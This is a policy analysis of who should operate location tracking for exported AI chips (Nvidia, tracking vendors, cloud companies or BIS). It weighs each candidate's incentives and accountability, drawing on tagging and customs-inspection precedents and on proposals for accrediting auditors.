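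CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), relaying an article in The Register, reports that the agent also sends network delays and that the chip signs the whole package. That would be more reassuring, but Nvidia's post mentions signatures only for the firmware measurements. If Nvidia's servers measure the delays themselves, the customer can make a chip look farther away but not much closer. If the servers accept a delay figure from the agent, the customer could alter the agent's open-source code to send any figure. BIS would need to know which method Nvidia uses before relying on the result.

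| What the service shows | Where the information comes from | How a dishonest customer might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware of Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips | Measurements that the chip signs and Nvidia checks | Extract the chip's key and use it elsewhere |
| Identity of older chips | Details that the agent reads from the server | Run an altered agent |
| The site, as documented | A zone label that the customer can set | Move the server and keep the label |
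| Whether the server is still running | Regular signals from the agent | Unenrol the server and say that it has been retired |

The last entry needs no technical skill. A single command removes the server's credentials and stops it from reporting. Nvidia's instructions recommend this command for retiring a machine, so a smuggled server would look the same as a scrapped one until someone asked to see the scrapped hardware.

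### What BIS would see in an audit

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". Neither its announcement nor its technical documents describe a BIS login or automatic reports to BIS. An official would most likely see an inventory report from the customer.

Customers can download this report as a spreadsheet, which is easy to edit. Since version 1.5 they can also request a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature, which lets an official check whether anyone has altered the report since Nvidia issued it, but not whether its zone labels are correct. The report may leave out part of the fleet, because the customer can filter it by zone, group, tag and date. An official would need to insist on an unfiltered report and compare it with the export licence.

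Access to the service's programming interface would be better, because the interface has exposed all the data since version 1.6. BIS could also ask Nvidia for the records. Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Secretary could demand them for his own registry. The customer could then no longer choose what BIS saw, but Nvidia still could.

### The cost of reporting a good customer

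Suppose that Nvidia's readings show a buyer diverting chips, and that the same buyer is about to place a repeat order worth $300 million. The figures here are purely illustrative. At a 70% margin, Nvidia would make $210 million on the order, and it loses that profit if it reports the buyer. If it keeps quiet and fills the order, it risks a penalty of twice the order's value, or $600 million. Silence pays when the expected penalty is smaller than the profit:

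chance of detection × $600 million < $210 million

This is true whenever the chance of detection is below 35%. That threshold is the margin divided by the penalty multiple (0.70 ÷ 2), so it doesn't depend on the size of the order.

The $600 million is a legal maximum. The Export Control Reform Act, as Congress passed it in 2018, caps the civil penalty for each violation at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In the example, the violation would be shipping the repeat order while knowing that the buyer diverts chips. Failing to report an old diversion may carry no such penalty unless the new regulations require operators to report. The June text allows but does not require the Secretary to impose that duty.

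The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If Nvidia expected to settle for half the maximum penalty, staying silent would be more profitable than reporting whenever the chance of detection was below 70%. But when chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell them to another buyer. If those sales recovered 80% of the lost profit, reporting would cost only $42 million, and with the maximum penalty, silence would be more profitable only if the chance of detection was below 7%. Nvidia therefore has the most to gain from silence when demand is weak.

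The sum also leaves out penalties that could be much larger than the fine. Under the 2018 Act, wilful violations can bring criminal fines of up to $1 million each and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which would cost Nvidia far more than one order. The government might hesitate to do this to its leading chip designer, though.

Nvidia's reputation has already suffered. *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that a credit rating agency put the company on notice for a possible downgrade, partly because of the diversion allegations. Nvidia also stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand after BIS tightened its rules in November. Nvidia as a whole therefore has good reason to catch smugglers before they provoke restrictions on everyone else, but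 a sales manager whose bonus depends on one large account may not share that incentive.

Transformer reported in 2025 that Nvidia feared losing the trust of overseas customers if they came to associate its chips with tracking. Reporting one buyer might therefore also put off others who had done nothing wrong.

The chance of detection also depends on who holds the records. If Nvidia holds the only record of a suspicious reading, BIS is less likely to find out that Nvidia ignored it. Giving BIS regular access to the readings would weaken Nvidia's incentive to stay silent, even if the penalty stayed the same.

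### Past sales and public denials

If Nvidia reports that chips were diverted, investigators may ask why it or one of its partners sold to that buyer. Nvidia would therefore be gathering evidence that could be used against it. American export rules also treat being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it, so if the tracking system alerts Nvidia to a likely diversion, a later sale that would otherwise have been legal can become a violation.

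BIS's know-your-customer guidance, which Senator Elizabeth Warren cited in a June 2026 letter, tells exporters to follow up on warning signs rather than ignore them. A designer worried about liability might still settle for coarse location data or be quick to assume that unresponsive chips are broken.

Nvidia's public statements suggest how it has treated evidence of diversion. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That year, according to Transformer, the Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly linked to shipments to DeepSeek. By December, American prosecutors had charged smuggling rings accused of trying to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors to China.

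After the Super Micro charges in March 2026, Warren, a Democrat, and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, disputed Nvidia's claim that it had not known about diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. Nvidia denied any awareness of the scheme or involvement in it. In June, Warren wrote to Nvidia's general counsel and the head of its board's audit committee, questioning the accuracy of the company's statements. The Senate Banking Committee announced the letter in *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026).

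By October Nvidia's position had shifted. Infobae quotes a statement in which the company said the diversion found by authorities and the media was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. On 3 December, after Huang had appeared before congressional committees, CafeF carried headlines saying he had acknowledged that some chips had gone to China.

An operator has to decide when a suspicious pattern is worth reporting, and Huang publicly set a very high threshold for doing so at a time when journalists and prosecutors were finding cases. None of this proves that Nvidia knew about a particular shipment and hid it. Criminal charges are not convictions, and Nvidia may have meant only that it had found no evidence itself.

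If Representative Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia is right, BIS should not rely on the industry's public statements to learn what the chips can do. However, according to Infobae, he did not ask why the company hadn't adopted tracking voluntarily, and the public objection to the bill came from the trade association rather than Nvidia.

### Megaspeed

American authorities are conducting a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, smuggled chips to China, according to Infobae, which cited NBC News. Megaspeed says it complies with export-control law and will cooperate. The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns* refers to reports of billions of dollars in chip sales to the company, much more than the repeat order in the example above.

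Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. An independent board committee was still investigating, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, and Huang said he supported the inquiry. Whatever the committee finds, staff who suspected Megaspeed would have had to raise their suspicions in a company whose chief executive reportedly had a personal tie to the customer.

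According to Infobae, the New York Times reported that a Commerce Department inquiry into Megaspeed moved to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. The order of events does not show why he contacted them or whether the contact affected the transfer. He may have been passing on information or defending a customer. An independent operator would have given officials a second source of information about the chips and less need to rely on Nvidia's account.

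Bloomberg separately found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to the same Megaspeed executive. Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to an unnamed Malaysian customer, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Fleet Intelligence could have raised an alarm only if the customer had first enrolled the servers, or if somebody had noticed that they were never enrolled. At present, a government can be responsible for the place where chips arrive without knowing who bought them. Malaysia's trade minister has since urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, to help prevent illegal re-exports.

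### Control of keys and firmware

Nvidia issues the certificates in its chips, writes their firmware and decides whether their measurements pass. A different operator would still depend on Nvidia for all three. Intel, for example, runs its own attestation service, which can cover machines that contain Nvidia chips. To check an Nvidia chip, Intel's service forwards the chip's evidence to Nvidia's service, then copies Nvidia's findings into a statement that Intel signs without doing its own check of the chip.

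Intel's documentation also describes a local verifier, which compares the measurements without sending them to Nvidia's service. An outside operator could use a similar tool but would still need certificates and correct firmware values from Nvidia.

Control of the keys also gives Nvidia a commercial reason to play down their weaknesses. It sells confidential computing, which uses the same security features to protect customers' data while a chip processes it. If Nvidia discovered that smugglers could extract a chip's key, telling BIS might also alarm those customers. Nvidia could also leave older chips, which smugglers still trade, without attestation because the update would earn it nothing.

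BIS can do more to limit Nvidia's control of the data. The open-source agent can send its readings to any server that accepts a common data format, according to the documentation Nvidia (2026) published with the code. The command for enrolling a server takes the receiving service's address, and the instructions for unenrolling mention switching to a different service. BIS might therefore be able to have each neocloud send a copy of its readings to a server that BIS controls. Nvidia would still vouch for the chips' identity, but if it withheld a reading, BIS would have its own copy.

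### What Nvidia learns about its customers

Fleet Intelligence collects far more data than a location check requires. To check a chip's location, an operator needs only the chip's identity, a signed reply and the time the reply took. Nvidia also receives a near-continuous record of how hard each chip is working, how much power it draws and how often it fails. For a neocloud, this record comes close to showing how well the business is doing.

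Nvidia sells neoclouds their chips and may compete with them through DGX Cloud. If it saw that half of a neocloud's machines were idle, it would know how urgently that neocloud needed new ones and could use this in a price negotiation. It could also learn which neoclouds were growing fast and try to win their customers. These are inferences from Nvidia's access, not from any known misuse.

The company already uses some of the data for another purpose. In its May post, Nvidia said it would gather anonymous information about faults across all the chips in the service to predict failures better. Customers who chose the service for its health checks may welcome this, but a foreign neocloud that must install it to keep buying chips has less choice about taking part.

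A narrower service would largely solve the problem. The agent already has an option to turn individual components on or off, so Nvidia could ask neoclouds for only the information BIS needs and leave health monitoring optional. Publishing the source code helps customers see what leaves their servers, but not what Nvidia does with the data afterwards.

The agent enrols only machines with supported Nvidia chips, so it wouldn't show Nvidia data centres that use only AMD's. But the Chip Security Act would apply to AMD's chips as well, and AMD is unlikely to want its customers' inventories on Nvidia's servers. If designers are the operators, BIS will probably have to deal with one system per designer, each with its own definition of a suspicious reading.

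### Nvidia's compliance measures

In addition to using software, Nvidia says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, which could expose the false zone label that the software might accept. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the company had cut the number of approved buyers in the region and sent inspectors to check whether businesses were genuine. This is the best evidence that Nvidia will give up sales to reduce smuggling, although it reportedly acted under pressure. The inspectors answer to Nvidia, however, and Nvidia did not commit in its November announcement to sending their findings to BIS.

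The board also set up a committee on national security and export controls in November, while Huang was away. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and two other directors are members. According to Nvidia's release, the committee would meet at least quarterly, hire independent experts and receive reports directly from the company's trade compliance and national security teams. This lets staff raise concerns about a large customer with directors as well as with the chief executive.

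On 30 November, a week after Huang's return, Nvidia announced the new post of chief compliance officer, reporting to Huang and the board. The Straits Times reported that under an earlier plan the officer would have reported through the new committee, and that Nvidia did not respond when asked about the change. Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, told the newspaper that reporting to both the chief executive and the board is normal, and that what matters is which of them can hire and fire the officer and set the officer's pay. Nvidia said it was considering external candidates. It also created a post for a vice-president to lead a team that will assess the security risks of products, services and customers.

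These posts could help with the conflict over lost sales, provided that the compliance officer can stop an order and his pay doesn't depend on the sale. They help less with past sales, because the people receiving his reports may have approved those sales or defended them in public. The directors also have a duty to Nvidia and its shareholders, who would be harmed by a damaging disclosure. These posts are a much weaker safeguard than the international rules for tobacco, which keep manufacturers from running the system that tracks their own products.

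The new posts and the committee leave Nvidia in control of the keys and do not limit how it uses its customers' data. The committee's outside experts are there to advise on law, national security and trade compliance. Nvidia has not said that they will test Fleet Intelligence or compare its readings with what the company tells BIS.

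## Tracking vendors and cloud companies as operators

A government that doesn't want Nvidia reporting on its own buyers could instead use a company that specialises in location checks, or rely on cloud companies to account for the chips in their own data centres. Neither would lose a chip sale by reporting a diversion, but both have other reasons not to report one.

### The vendors and their letter

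On 18 June 2026, six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act. According to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, they argued that the act would bring chip companies more sales, faster export approvals and access to new markets. The story names three of the signers: GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis.

These companies sell different things. GeoComply checks that customers of Amazon Prime Video, FanDuel and the BBC are in places where those companies are allowed to serve them. Multibeam makes electron-beam machines that chip factories can use to write a separate identity into each chip. Fortaegis develops security hardware. GeoComply could offer a tracking service for existing chips, while the other two would probably gain more from a rule that required new hardware. The June text of the Act does not direct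 the Commerce Secretary to mandate physical changes, so it suits GeoComply best.

Some vendors would supply a part and leave the tracking to others. One chip-security company told Semiconductor Engineering that its security processor could measure a chip's distance from trusted servers each time the chip starts. The chip designer would have to build this in.

All six signers had an interest in the outcome, and NBC News noted that GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis would probably benefit from a mandate. Financial interests also opposed chip legislation. Eastland reported that Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive in December that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his.

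A vendor's interest is a reason to read its technical claims closely. In its paper urging Congress to pass the Act, GeoComply calls the chip's secret key "unextractable", although Tee and Happel warn that Nvidia did not design the relevant features to resist advanced physical attacks. On its sales page, *Location verification for export controls*, GeoComply promises customers only to "help determine" whether a device is in its declared jurisdiction. BIS would do better to plan around this weaker claim.

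### How GeoComply would verify location

GeoComply proposes the ping method, using landmark servers in friendly countries that it calls "Ground Truth" servers. The servers also ping one another, so if an intruder falsified the times at one server, they would disagree with the times at the rest. This defends well against a break-in at a single site, but offers no protection against a company that owns all the servers and could alter their records consistently. GeoComply says "trusted entities" would control the servers but does not specify who they would be.

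The paper says that a well-designed system can cope with the usual network delays, but gives no error rates for AI chips.

It cites financial sanctions as a precedent. The Treasury's sanctions office recommends that companies use geolocation data to avoid serving people in sanctioned places, and American agencies have fined financial institutions billions of dollars for serving such people. This shows that companies will buy location checks when they fear a fine. But a bank usually loses little by blocking one account, whereas a chip exporter might lose an order worth hundreds of millions. The bank's customer is also unlikely to have the skills or the money of a smuggling ring with physical access to the hardware.

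GeoComply sells the service to exporters' compliance teams. According to GeoComply, the client can configure the risk thresholds and decide how the system escalates an alert, within the client's own policies and regulators' expectations. This makes sense for a company managing its own legal risk, but if BIS relied on the results, the vendor would be much less independent than it looked, because the exporter could set the threshold high enough that few alerts reached anyone.

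### What a vendor stands to lose

The exporter is also the vendor's customer, so a vendor that reports too much may lose the contract to a more lenient rival. The vendor may also sell the exporter other services. GeoComply already works for Amazon's video service, and Amazon's cloud business is one of the largest buyers of AI chips. Nothing suggests that this has influenced GeoComply, but a government choosing an operator would want to know how much of the operator's revenue comes from companies whose chips it would track.

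A vendor paid per tracked chip has a financial reason to keep chips on its list after they stop responding. Suppose it charges $20 a year per chip and 1,000 chips stop responding. It loses $20,000 a year if it removes them, but nothing if it lists them as temporarily offline. The sum is small, but the same incentive applies to every chip that stops responding, and diverted chips are easier to hide when many others are listed as temporarily offline.

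A vendor also has to decide whether to report its own mistakes. If police find a chip in Shenzhen that the vendor's records have shown in Malaysia for six months, the vendor's calibration may be wrong for every other chip in the area. If the vendor told BIS, BIS could recheck those chips, but the vendor might lose its place in the scheme.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, even if the chip changes hands several times. The entity could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If every exporter hired its own vendor instead, a chip could drop out of both vendors' records when one vendor's client resold it to another's. But a vendor with sole responsibility would soon hold all the past readings, the calibration data and the contacts at each data centre, which would make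 it hard for BIS to replace that vendor.

CSET proposes starting with a trial period in which each responsible company chooses its own method. BIS could then mandate the best one. The trial would let BIS compare vendors while it still has several. Keeping a second network of landmarks afterwards might be affordable. Transformer reported an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is well above what IAPS's 2024 estimate implied, but small compared with the value of the chips.

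### Cloud companies that vouch for their own chips

A cloud company counts its chips anyway, because it rents them out. The company attestation option in the June text would let an American cloud company certify that count to BIS if it had continuous and secure control of the chips.

Such a statement is more believable from a cloud company than from a distributor because the cloud company has continuous control of the chips. It decides who enters the building, its staff would notice an empty rack, and its power and network records would show when machines stopped running. Unlike a shell company, it also has offices, executives and assets within reach of American prosecutors.

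A cloud provider that can earn high rents from its chips also has little commercial reason to sell them to a smuggler. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. That is $80,000 per chip, before the provider's costs. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive put the price of a chip of that generation at $30,000 to $40,000.

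That reason weakens as chips age. An old chip earns less in rent but may still sell for a good price in China, and the company has a legitimate reason to remove it from the count when it breaks or is scrapped. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee required the company to certify that all its chips were accounted for and that it had secure control and operation of them. The June 2026 text extended the required control to repair and disposal, when a chip can most easily leave the building with its paperwork in order.

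This is still self-reporting, because the same company certifies both that its controls are secure and that no chips are missing. A site manager who finds 40 chips gone may prefer to record them as scrapped, since reporting the loss would mean admitting that the controls failed, and the company could lose the right to vouch for its other sites. Head office may then sign a false statement in good faith. BIS could not tell from the statement that chips were missing, and would need pings, a visit or the disposal records to find out.

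An American headquarters is also a weak guide to who controls a company. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified RiCloud AI, a San Jose data-centre company and one of Nvidia's "preferred partners", as the subsidiary of a Chinese firm. Nvidia classifies its sales to RiCloud AI as American. Existing export controls address this with a test based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains. The Secretary could apply the same test before accepting attestations.

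Even a truthful location attestation does not show who uses the chips. The Carnegie Endowment cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips remotely through a data centre in Indonesia. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented computing of this kind supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. The cloud company has customer records that would reveal such use, but if it reports a Chinese tenant, it could lose the rent that made its location statement credible. The November 2026 rule makes some of these arrangements subject to a licence, which gives an honest report more serious consequences.

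Cloud companies could also run landmarks for everyone else, but a company that times a rival's chips can learn roughly where they are and how many the rival has. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, so they compete with Nvidia as well as buying from it. Renting out the servers, as Google did for the H100 demonstration, is less of a problem if another operator controls the software and the readings.

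### Electronic tagging in Britain

Britain's Ministry of Justice paid two security companies, G4S and Serco, to monitor offenders who wore electronic tags. The companies charged by the day and also kept the records of whom they were monitoring. In 2013, while preparing to award new contracts, the ministry noticed problems with the bills and brought in the accountants PwC.

In July that year the Justice Secretary, Chris Grayling, told Parliament that the companies had charged for people who were back in prison, had left the country or, in a few cases, had died. Some of the charges had continued for years after monitoring stopped. According to press reports at the time, the companies were billing for about 18,000 people when only about 15,000 had active tags. The National Audit Office found that they had also charged more than once for people under several orders.

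Grayling first estimated the overcharging at in the low tens of millions of pounds. The ministry then rejected G4S's offer of about £24 million, and G4S eventually agreed to repay about £109 million. Serco repaid about £70 million. Grayling said ministry staff had found some of the billing problems in 2008 but had done nothing substantial about them.

The later criminal settlements concerned a different deception. The Serious Fraud Office found that the companies had misled the ministry about how much profit they were making, which helped them avoid returning some of it. A Serco subsidiary accepted responsibility for fraud and false accounting in 2019 and paid a £19.2 million penalty. A G4S subsidiary accepted responsibility for fraud in 2020 and paid £38.5 million. Prosecutors also charged several former executives, but both cases collapsed without a conviction.

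Replacing the companies was harder than punishing them. The ministry hired another contractor, Capita, to manage the service, but Capita at first had to use G4S's and Serco's equipment and systems. In 2017 G4S won a contract to supply new tags, and in 2024 Serco took over the monitoring service again.

A chip-tracking vendor could be in much the same position if it were paid per chip and kept the only list. Errors in that list would have worse consequences, because a chip that is still listed after it has left the building may be on its way to China. The British errors mostly wasted public money, because the ministry paid to monitor people who no longer needed it.

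However, chips are easier to count than tagged offenders, because a working chip can produce a signed reply on demand, while news that a court has ended a tag order can take weeks to reach the contractor. A government could pay only for chips that had replied that month and check a sample of the signatures itself. The vendor would then have no reason to keep counting chips that don't reply, though it might become too willing to accept doubtful replies. If exporters or data-centre owners pay for tracking instead, they will check the bill, but they may be happy with a vendor that never finds anything.

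### Inspectors for hire in customs

From the 1960s, and especially in the 1980s and 1990s, dozens of developing countries hired companies such as the Swiss firm SGS to inspect their imports before shipment. Importers often understated the value of goods to reduce the duty, and corrupt customs officers let them. The company checked the goods in the exporting country and sent the importing government its own estimate of their value and tariff category, which officials could compare with the importer's declaration. The company typically charged about 1% of the value of the goods.

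The most favourable evidence comes from the economist Dean Yang's *Integrity for Hire* (2008), which compared countries before and after they started such programmes. Revenue from import duties grew 6 to 8 percentage points a year faster in the first five years, while revenue from other taxes showed no similar change. Yang estimated that the extra duty was worth 2.6 times what the programmes cost. Governments chose when to hire inspectors, so some of the gain may have come from other customs reforms made at the same time.

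Results for individual countries are much less consistent. In *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* (2006), José Anson, Olivier Cadot and Marcelo Olarreaga looked for fraud by comparing exporting countries' records of goods sent with importing countries' records of goods received. They found that inspection reduced fraud in the Philippines, had no significant effect in Indonesia and increased fraud in Argentina.

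Even the Philippine success had limits. Yang's *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (2008) found that when the Philippines extended inspection to smaller shipments from some countries, importers stopped splitting their goods into small shipments but sent more of them through duty-free export zones, which the inspectors did not cover. The shift was so large that Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance had stayed the same.

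Better information also helps only if the people who receive it are willing to use it. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard et al., 2020) found that when an outside company advised customs officials in Madagascar on the value of suspicious imports, fraud findings rose by about 22 percentage points. But the advice had a much smaller effect on revenue where potential tax losses were large, which is where officials had the most to gain from a bribe.

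The finding on displacement is probably the most relevant to chips. If location checks make smuggling harder, Chinese companies can rent more computing power abroad, as many already do. A fall in the number of missing chips would then overstate what the checks had achieved. The Malagasy result is also relevant to BIS's backlog of inspection reports, though the auditors blamed the backlog on weak supervision at BIS, not bribery.

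The revenue gains are a poor guide to what chip tracking might achieve. A customs inspector checks goods once, before they leave, whereas a chip operator has to keep checking for years. Governments could also judge customs programmes by the duty collected, which rose when importers made more honest declarations. Chip tracking has no such measure because nobody knows how many chips smugglers move, so a government could pay a poor operator for years without noticing. A trade agreement in force since 2017 bars members of the World Trade Organization from requiring pre-shipment inspection for valuation or tariff classification.

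### Comparing the four candidates

A government agency has no customers to protect, but it may favour the administration's policies. The historian Chris Miller told Transformer in 2025 that the White House had shifted towards prioritising American chip companies' market share. An administration promoting chip exports might not welcome evidence that many of the chips ended up in China. However, the agency would have to answer to Congress and to an inspector general, who has already exposed BIS's overdue inspections.

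| Candidate | Access | Incentives | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Controls keys and firmware, and knows the first buyers | Reporting can cost repeat orders and expose its own past sales, but unchecked smuggling may bring wider restrictions | Faces export penalties, though a government may hesitate to bar its leading designer |
| Specialist vendor | Can time replies, but needs public keys from the designer and cooperation from the chip's owner | Has no chip sales to lose, but may want to please its clients, keep chips on its books and hide its mistakes | Answers mainly through its contract, which means little if nobody can replace it |
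| Cloud company | Controls the building and holds power, repair and customer records for its own chips | Wants to keep chips that earn rent, but may lose that rent by reporting a tenant, or its standing by reporting a loss | Has assets and executives within reach of American law, but outsiders don't see the count |
| Government | Can demand records and investigate, but lacks the designer's keys and firmware | Earns nothing from the chips, but may have trade policies or backlogs to defend | Answers to Congress, the courts and its inspector general, often years later |

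CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A specialist vendor looks better placed than Nvidia to handle timing chips' responses, as long as the exporter cannot set the vendor's alert thresholds or dismiss it for reporting. A cloud company is better placed to explain why a chip in its building has stopped responding, so the vendor would still need to ask the company. Certification is important because without it BIS would be relying on whichever vendor the exporter hired.

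## How an operator or auditor would be accredited

Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald of IAPS offer the fullest plan for accrediting private firms to check AI chips. They propose that BIS accredit independent, for-profit export auditors. For certain classes of exports, the importer would have to hire an accredited firm, which would be responsible for detecting diversion.

### Which exports need an auditor, and what the auditor looks for

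The main candidates for audits are AI chips and the machines that make chips. BIS could make an audit a condition of an export licence, or it could create a licence exception for buyers with an approved auditor.

A licence exception would reward buyers for being audited, because they wouldn't have to wait for BIS to decide on an application. Mainly foreign buyers would want it, because the November 2026 licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and other countries already exempt certain US-related parties. But BIS would lose the chance to refuse a suspicious buyer in advance, and an auditor mostly checks chips that the buyer already has.

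The auditor would verify who has the AI chips and that nobody has moved them to an illegal location. Chipmaking machines are large, expensive and rarely smuggled, so for those the auditor would instead look at who uses them and for what. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies legally imported machines for making older types of chip and then used them to make advanced ones.

IAPS's standard method is a random visit, in which the inspector checks that the number of servers is as expected and examines a few closely. In Avellar and Grunewald's more detailed version, the company first sends its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and its shipping and receiving logs. On site, the inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list and take photographs that record the time and place. They then report any discrepancies to BIS, with explanations or proposed corrections.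 Because a smuggler can forge serial numbers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them as a first screen and confirming a working chip's identity by attestation. An auditor therefore needs staff who can run that test, and BIS could ask applicants to demonstrate it.

The auditor also has to know which chips should be in the building. BIS's current record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, so BIS would need to create a duty for audited importers similar to the one under the now-abolished Data Center Validated End-User authorisation. Companies with that authorisation had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest giving auditors secure access to export filings, which the government keeps confidential for commercial and security reasons. An auditor with that access could learn a lot about its clients' competitors, so accreditation would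 have to cover data protection as well as inspection skills.

Avellar and Grunewald warn against relying on inspections alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early safeguards depended heavily on routine inspections, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Detecting diversion is somewhat easier for chips, because an auditor who visits the right data centre can notice that chips are missing without finding out where they went. But the auditor needs a complete list of what the importer bought. If the importer chooses which purchases to declare, the auditor may never hear of the diverted ones.

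### Who could apply

IAPS suggests several kinds of applicant: the Big Four accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV, manufacturers, and new specialist firms. SGS did similar work in the customs programmes of the 1980s and 1990s. BIS would set the standards, approve each firm's audit plan and let accredited firms of any type compete for clients.

The inclusion of manufacturers is surprising. If Nvidia could audit the buyers of its own chips, its interest in repeat orders would create the conflict that an independent auditor is supposed to avoid. Engineers at a company that makes chipmaking machines can probably tell when a customer has set up a machine for advanced chips, but the company also wants to keep that customer. BIS could let manufacturers audit only products that they neither make nor sell.

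The 2026 state laws on AI auditors don't give BIS a ready supply of candidates. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 also deals with auditing. Both laws concern companies that develop AI systems, not the location of chips, so a firm that is good at examining a developer's safety procedures may have no experience inspecting servers.

### What auditors would earn, and what they could lose

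IAPS estimates a cost of $2.5 million a year per million chips, or $2.50 per chip. An importer with 10,000 chips would pay about $25,000 a year, which is negligible beside the price of the chips. But three firms sharing the work on a million chips would each take in only about $830,000 a year, and would have to pay for foreign travel, secure computer systems and accreditation out of it. A Big Four firm might not want the work, or might sell audits cheaply to win consulting work from the same clients. If a visit really costs several times more than IAPS estimates, as seems likely, the higher fees would attract more applicants and still cost importers little.

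Competition would probably make audits cheaper, as IAPS expects, but importers, like a tracking vendor's clients, would have little reason to pay more for an auditor who finds more diversions. IAPS's outline of the scheme doesn't reward auditors for finding them. It relies on BIS to approve good audit plans and penalise auditors who don't carry them out.

If a plan requires 70 visits a month and the auditor makes only 50, BIS has a clear case against it. But an auditor that makes all 70 and fails to notice a room full of replicas can argue that it did what it promised. BIS could deal with this by making the plans more specific, for example by requiring attestations from a set number of chips at every site.

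The penalty also has to be large enough to offset the low chance of being caught. IAPS's estimate implies a cost of about $3,000 per visit, so an auditor who invents a visit saves that amount. If BIS rechecked one visit in 50, the penalty would have to exceed $150,000 per invented visit to make inventing visits unprofitable.

A more serious penalty would be losing accreditation. IAPS compares its scheme to BIS's Validated End-User programme, in which BIS vets companies, reads their periodic reports, coordinates site visits and revokes authorisations. Removing an auditor would be harder than revoking a company's authorisation, because it would also affect the auditor's clients. An importer whose licence exception depends on having an approved auditor would lose its auditor through no fault of its own. BIS could give the importer a few months to find a replacement, but that only helps if another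 auditor has staff available. If one firm audited most of the chips in Malaysia, BIS might tolerate poor work from it for a long time.

### Whether BIS could run the scheme

IAPS argues that BIS could probably manage with its current resources, despite the objection that it lacks the staff. IAPS estimates, with high uncertainty, that a team of three could start the programme in two to five months and that six to 14 people could run it.

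BIS now carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year for goods of every kind. At IAPS's rate of 70 inspections a month per million chips, two million chips would require 1,680 audit reports a year. Each member of a team of six would handle 280 reports, or more than one every working day. In a team of 14, each would handle 120, or about one every two working days. That seems feasible for reports that find nothing wrong, especially with better software than BIS has now. But a suspicious report could take weeks to investigate, and BIS has a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The estimate is therefore reasonable for supervising the auditors, but BIS would need other people to follow up what they found.

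### What a landmark operator would have to prove

An auditor works one visit at a time, so BIS can limit the damage from a bad auditor by sending a different one next time. A landmark operator works continuously, and a fault in its system can affect every chip it tracks. Certifying an operator would therefore take more detailed criteria than those in IAPS's scheme for auditors. Some of the criteria below come from published proposals, and the others are inferences from the jobs an operator does.

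| What the operator must show | Evidence BIS could request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from chip sellers and owners | Ownership records, and a list of clients with the revenue from each | CSET recommends a certified third party to avoid conflicts of interest; the evidence is inferred |
| True server locations | Site visits, and timing tests from servers that BIS controls | Avellar and Grunewald's method needs landmarks at known places; the tests are inferred |
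| Secure servers and keys | Keys in protected hardware, and a record of every change to the key list | Avellar and Grunewald warn that an intruder could falsify timings; the custody rules are inferred |
| Known error rates | Results from machines at known places in each region | Inferred from the jobs of calibrating and estimating location |
| Trustworthy staff | Security clearances for those who see government secrets | Inferred from the reporting job |
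| Adequate records | Original timings as well as conclusions, kept for a fixed period | Inferred from the registry and reporting jobs |
| Prompt notice of incidents | A deadline for reporting intrusions, clock faults and calibration errors | Inferred from the jobs of running and calibrating landmarks |
| A workable handover | Copies of the registry, software and calibration data that BIS can use | Inferred from the continuous nature of the work |

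BIS could test a landmark's location the same way the landmark tests a chip's. If a BIS server in Singapore gets a signed reply from the landmark within 1 ms, the machine that signed it is no more than 100 km away. A site visit would still be necessary, because the operator could have copied the landmark's key to another machine.

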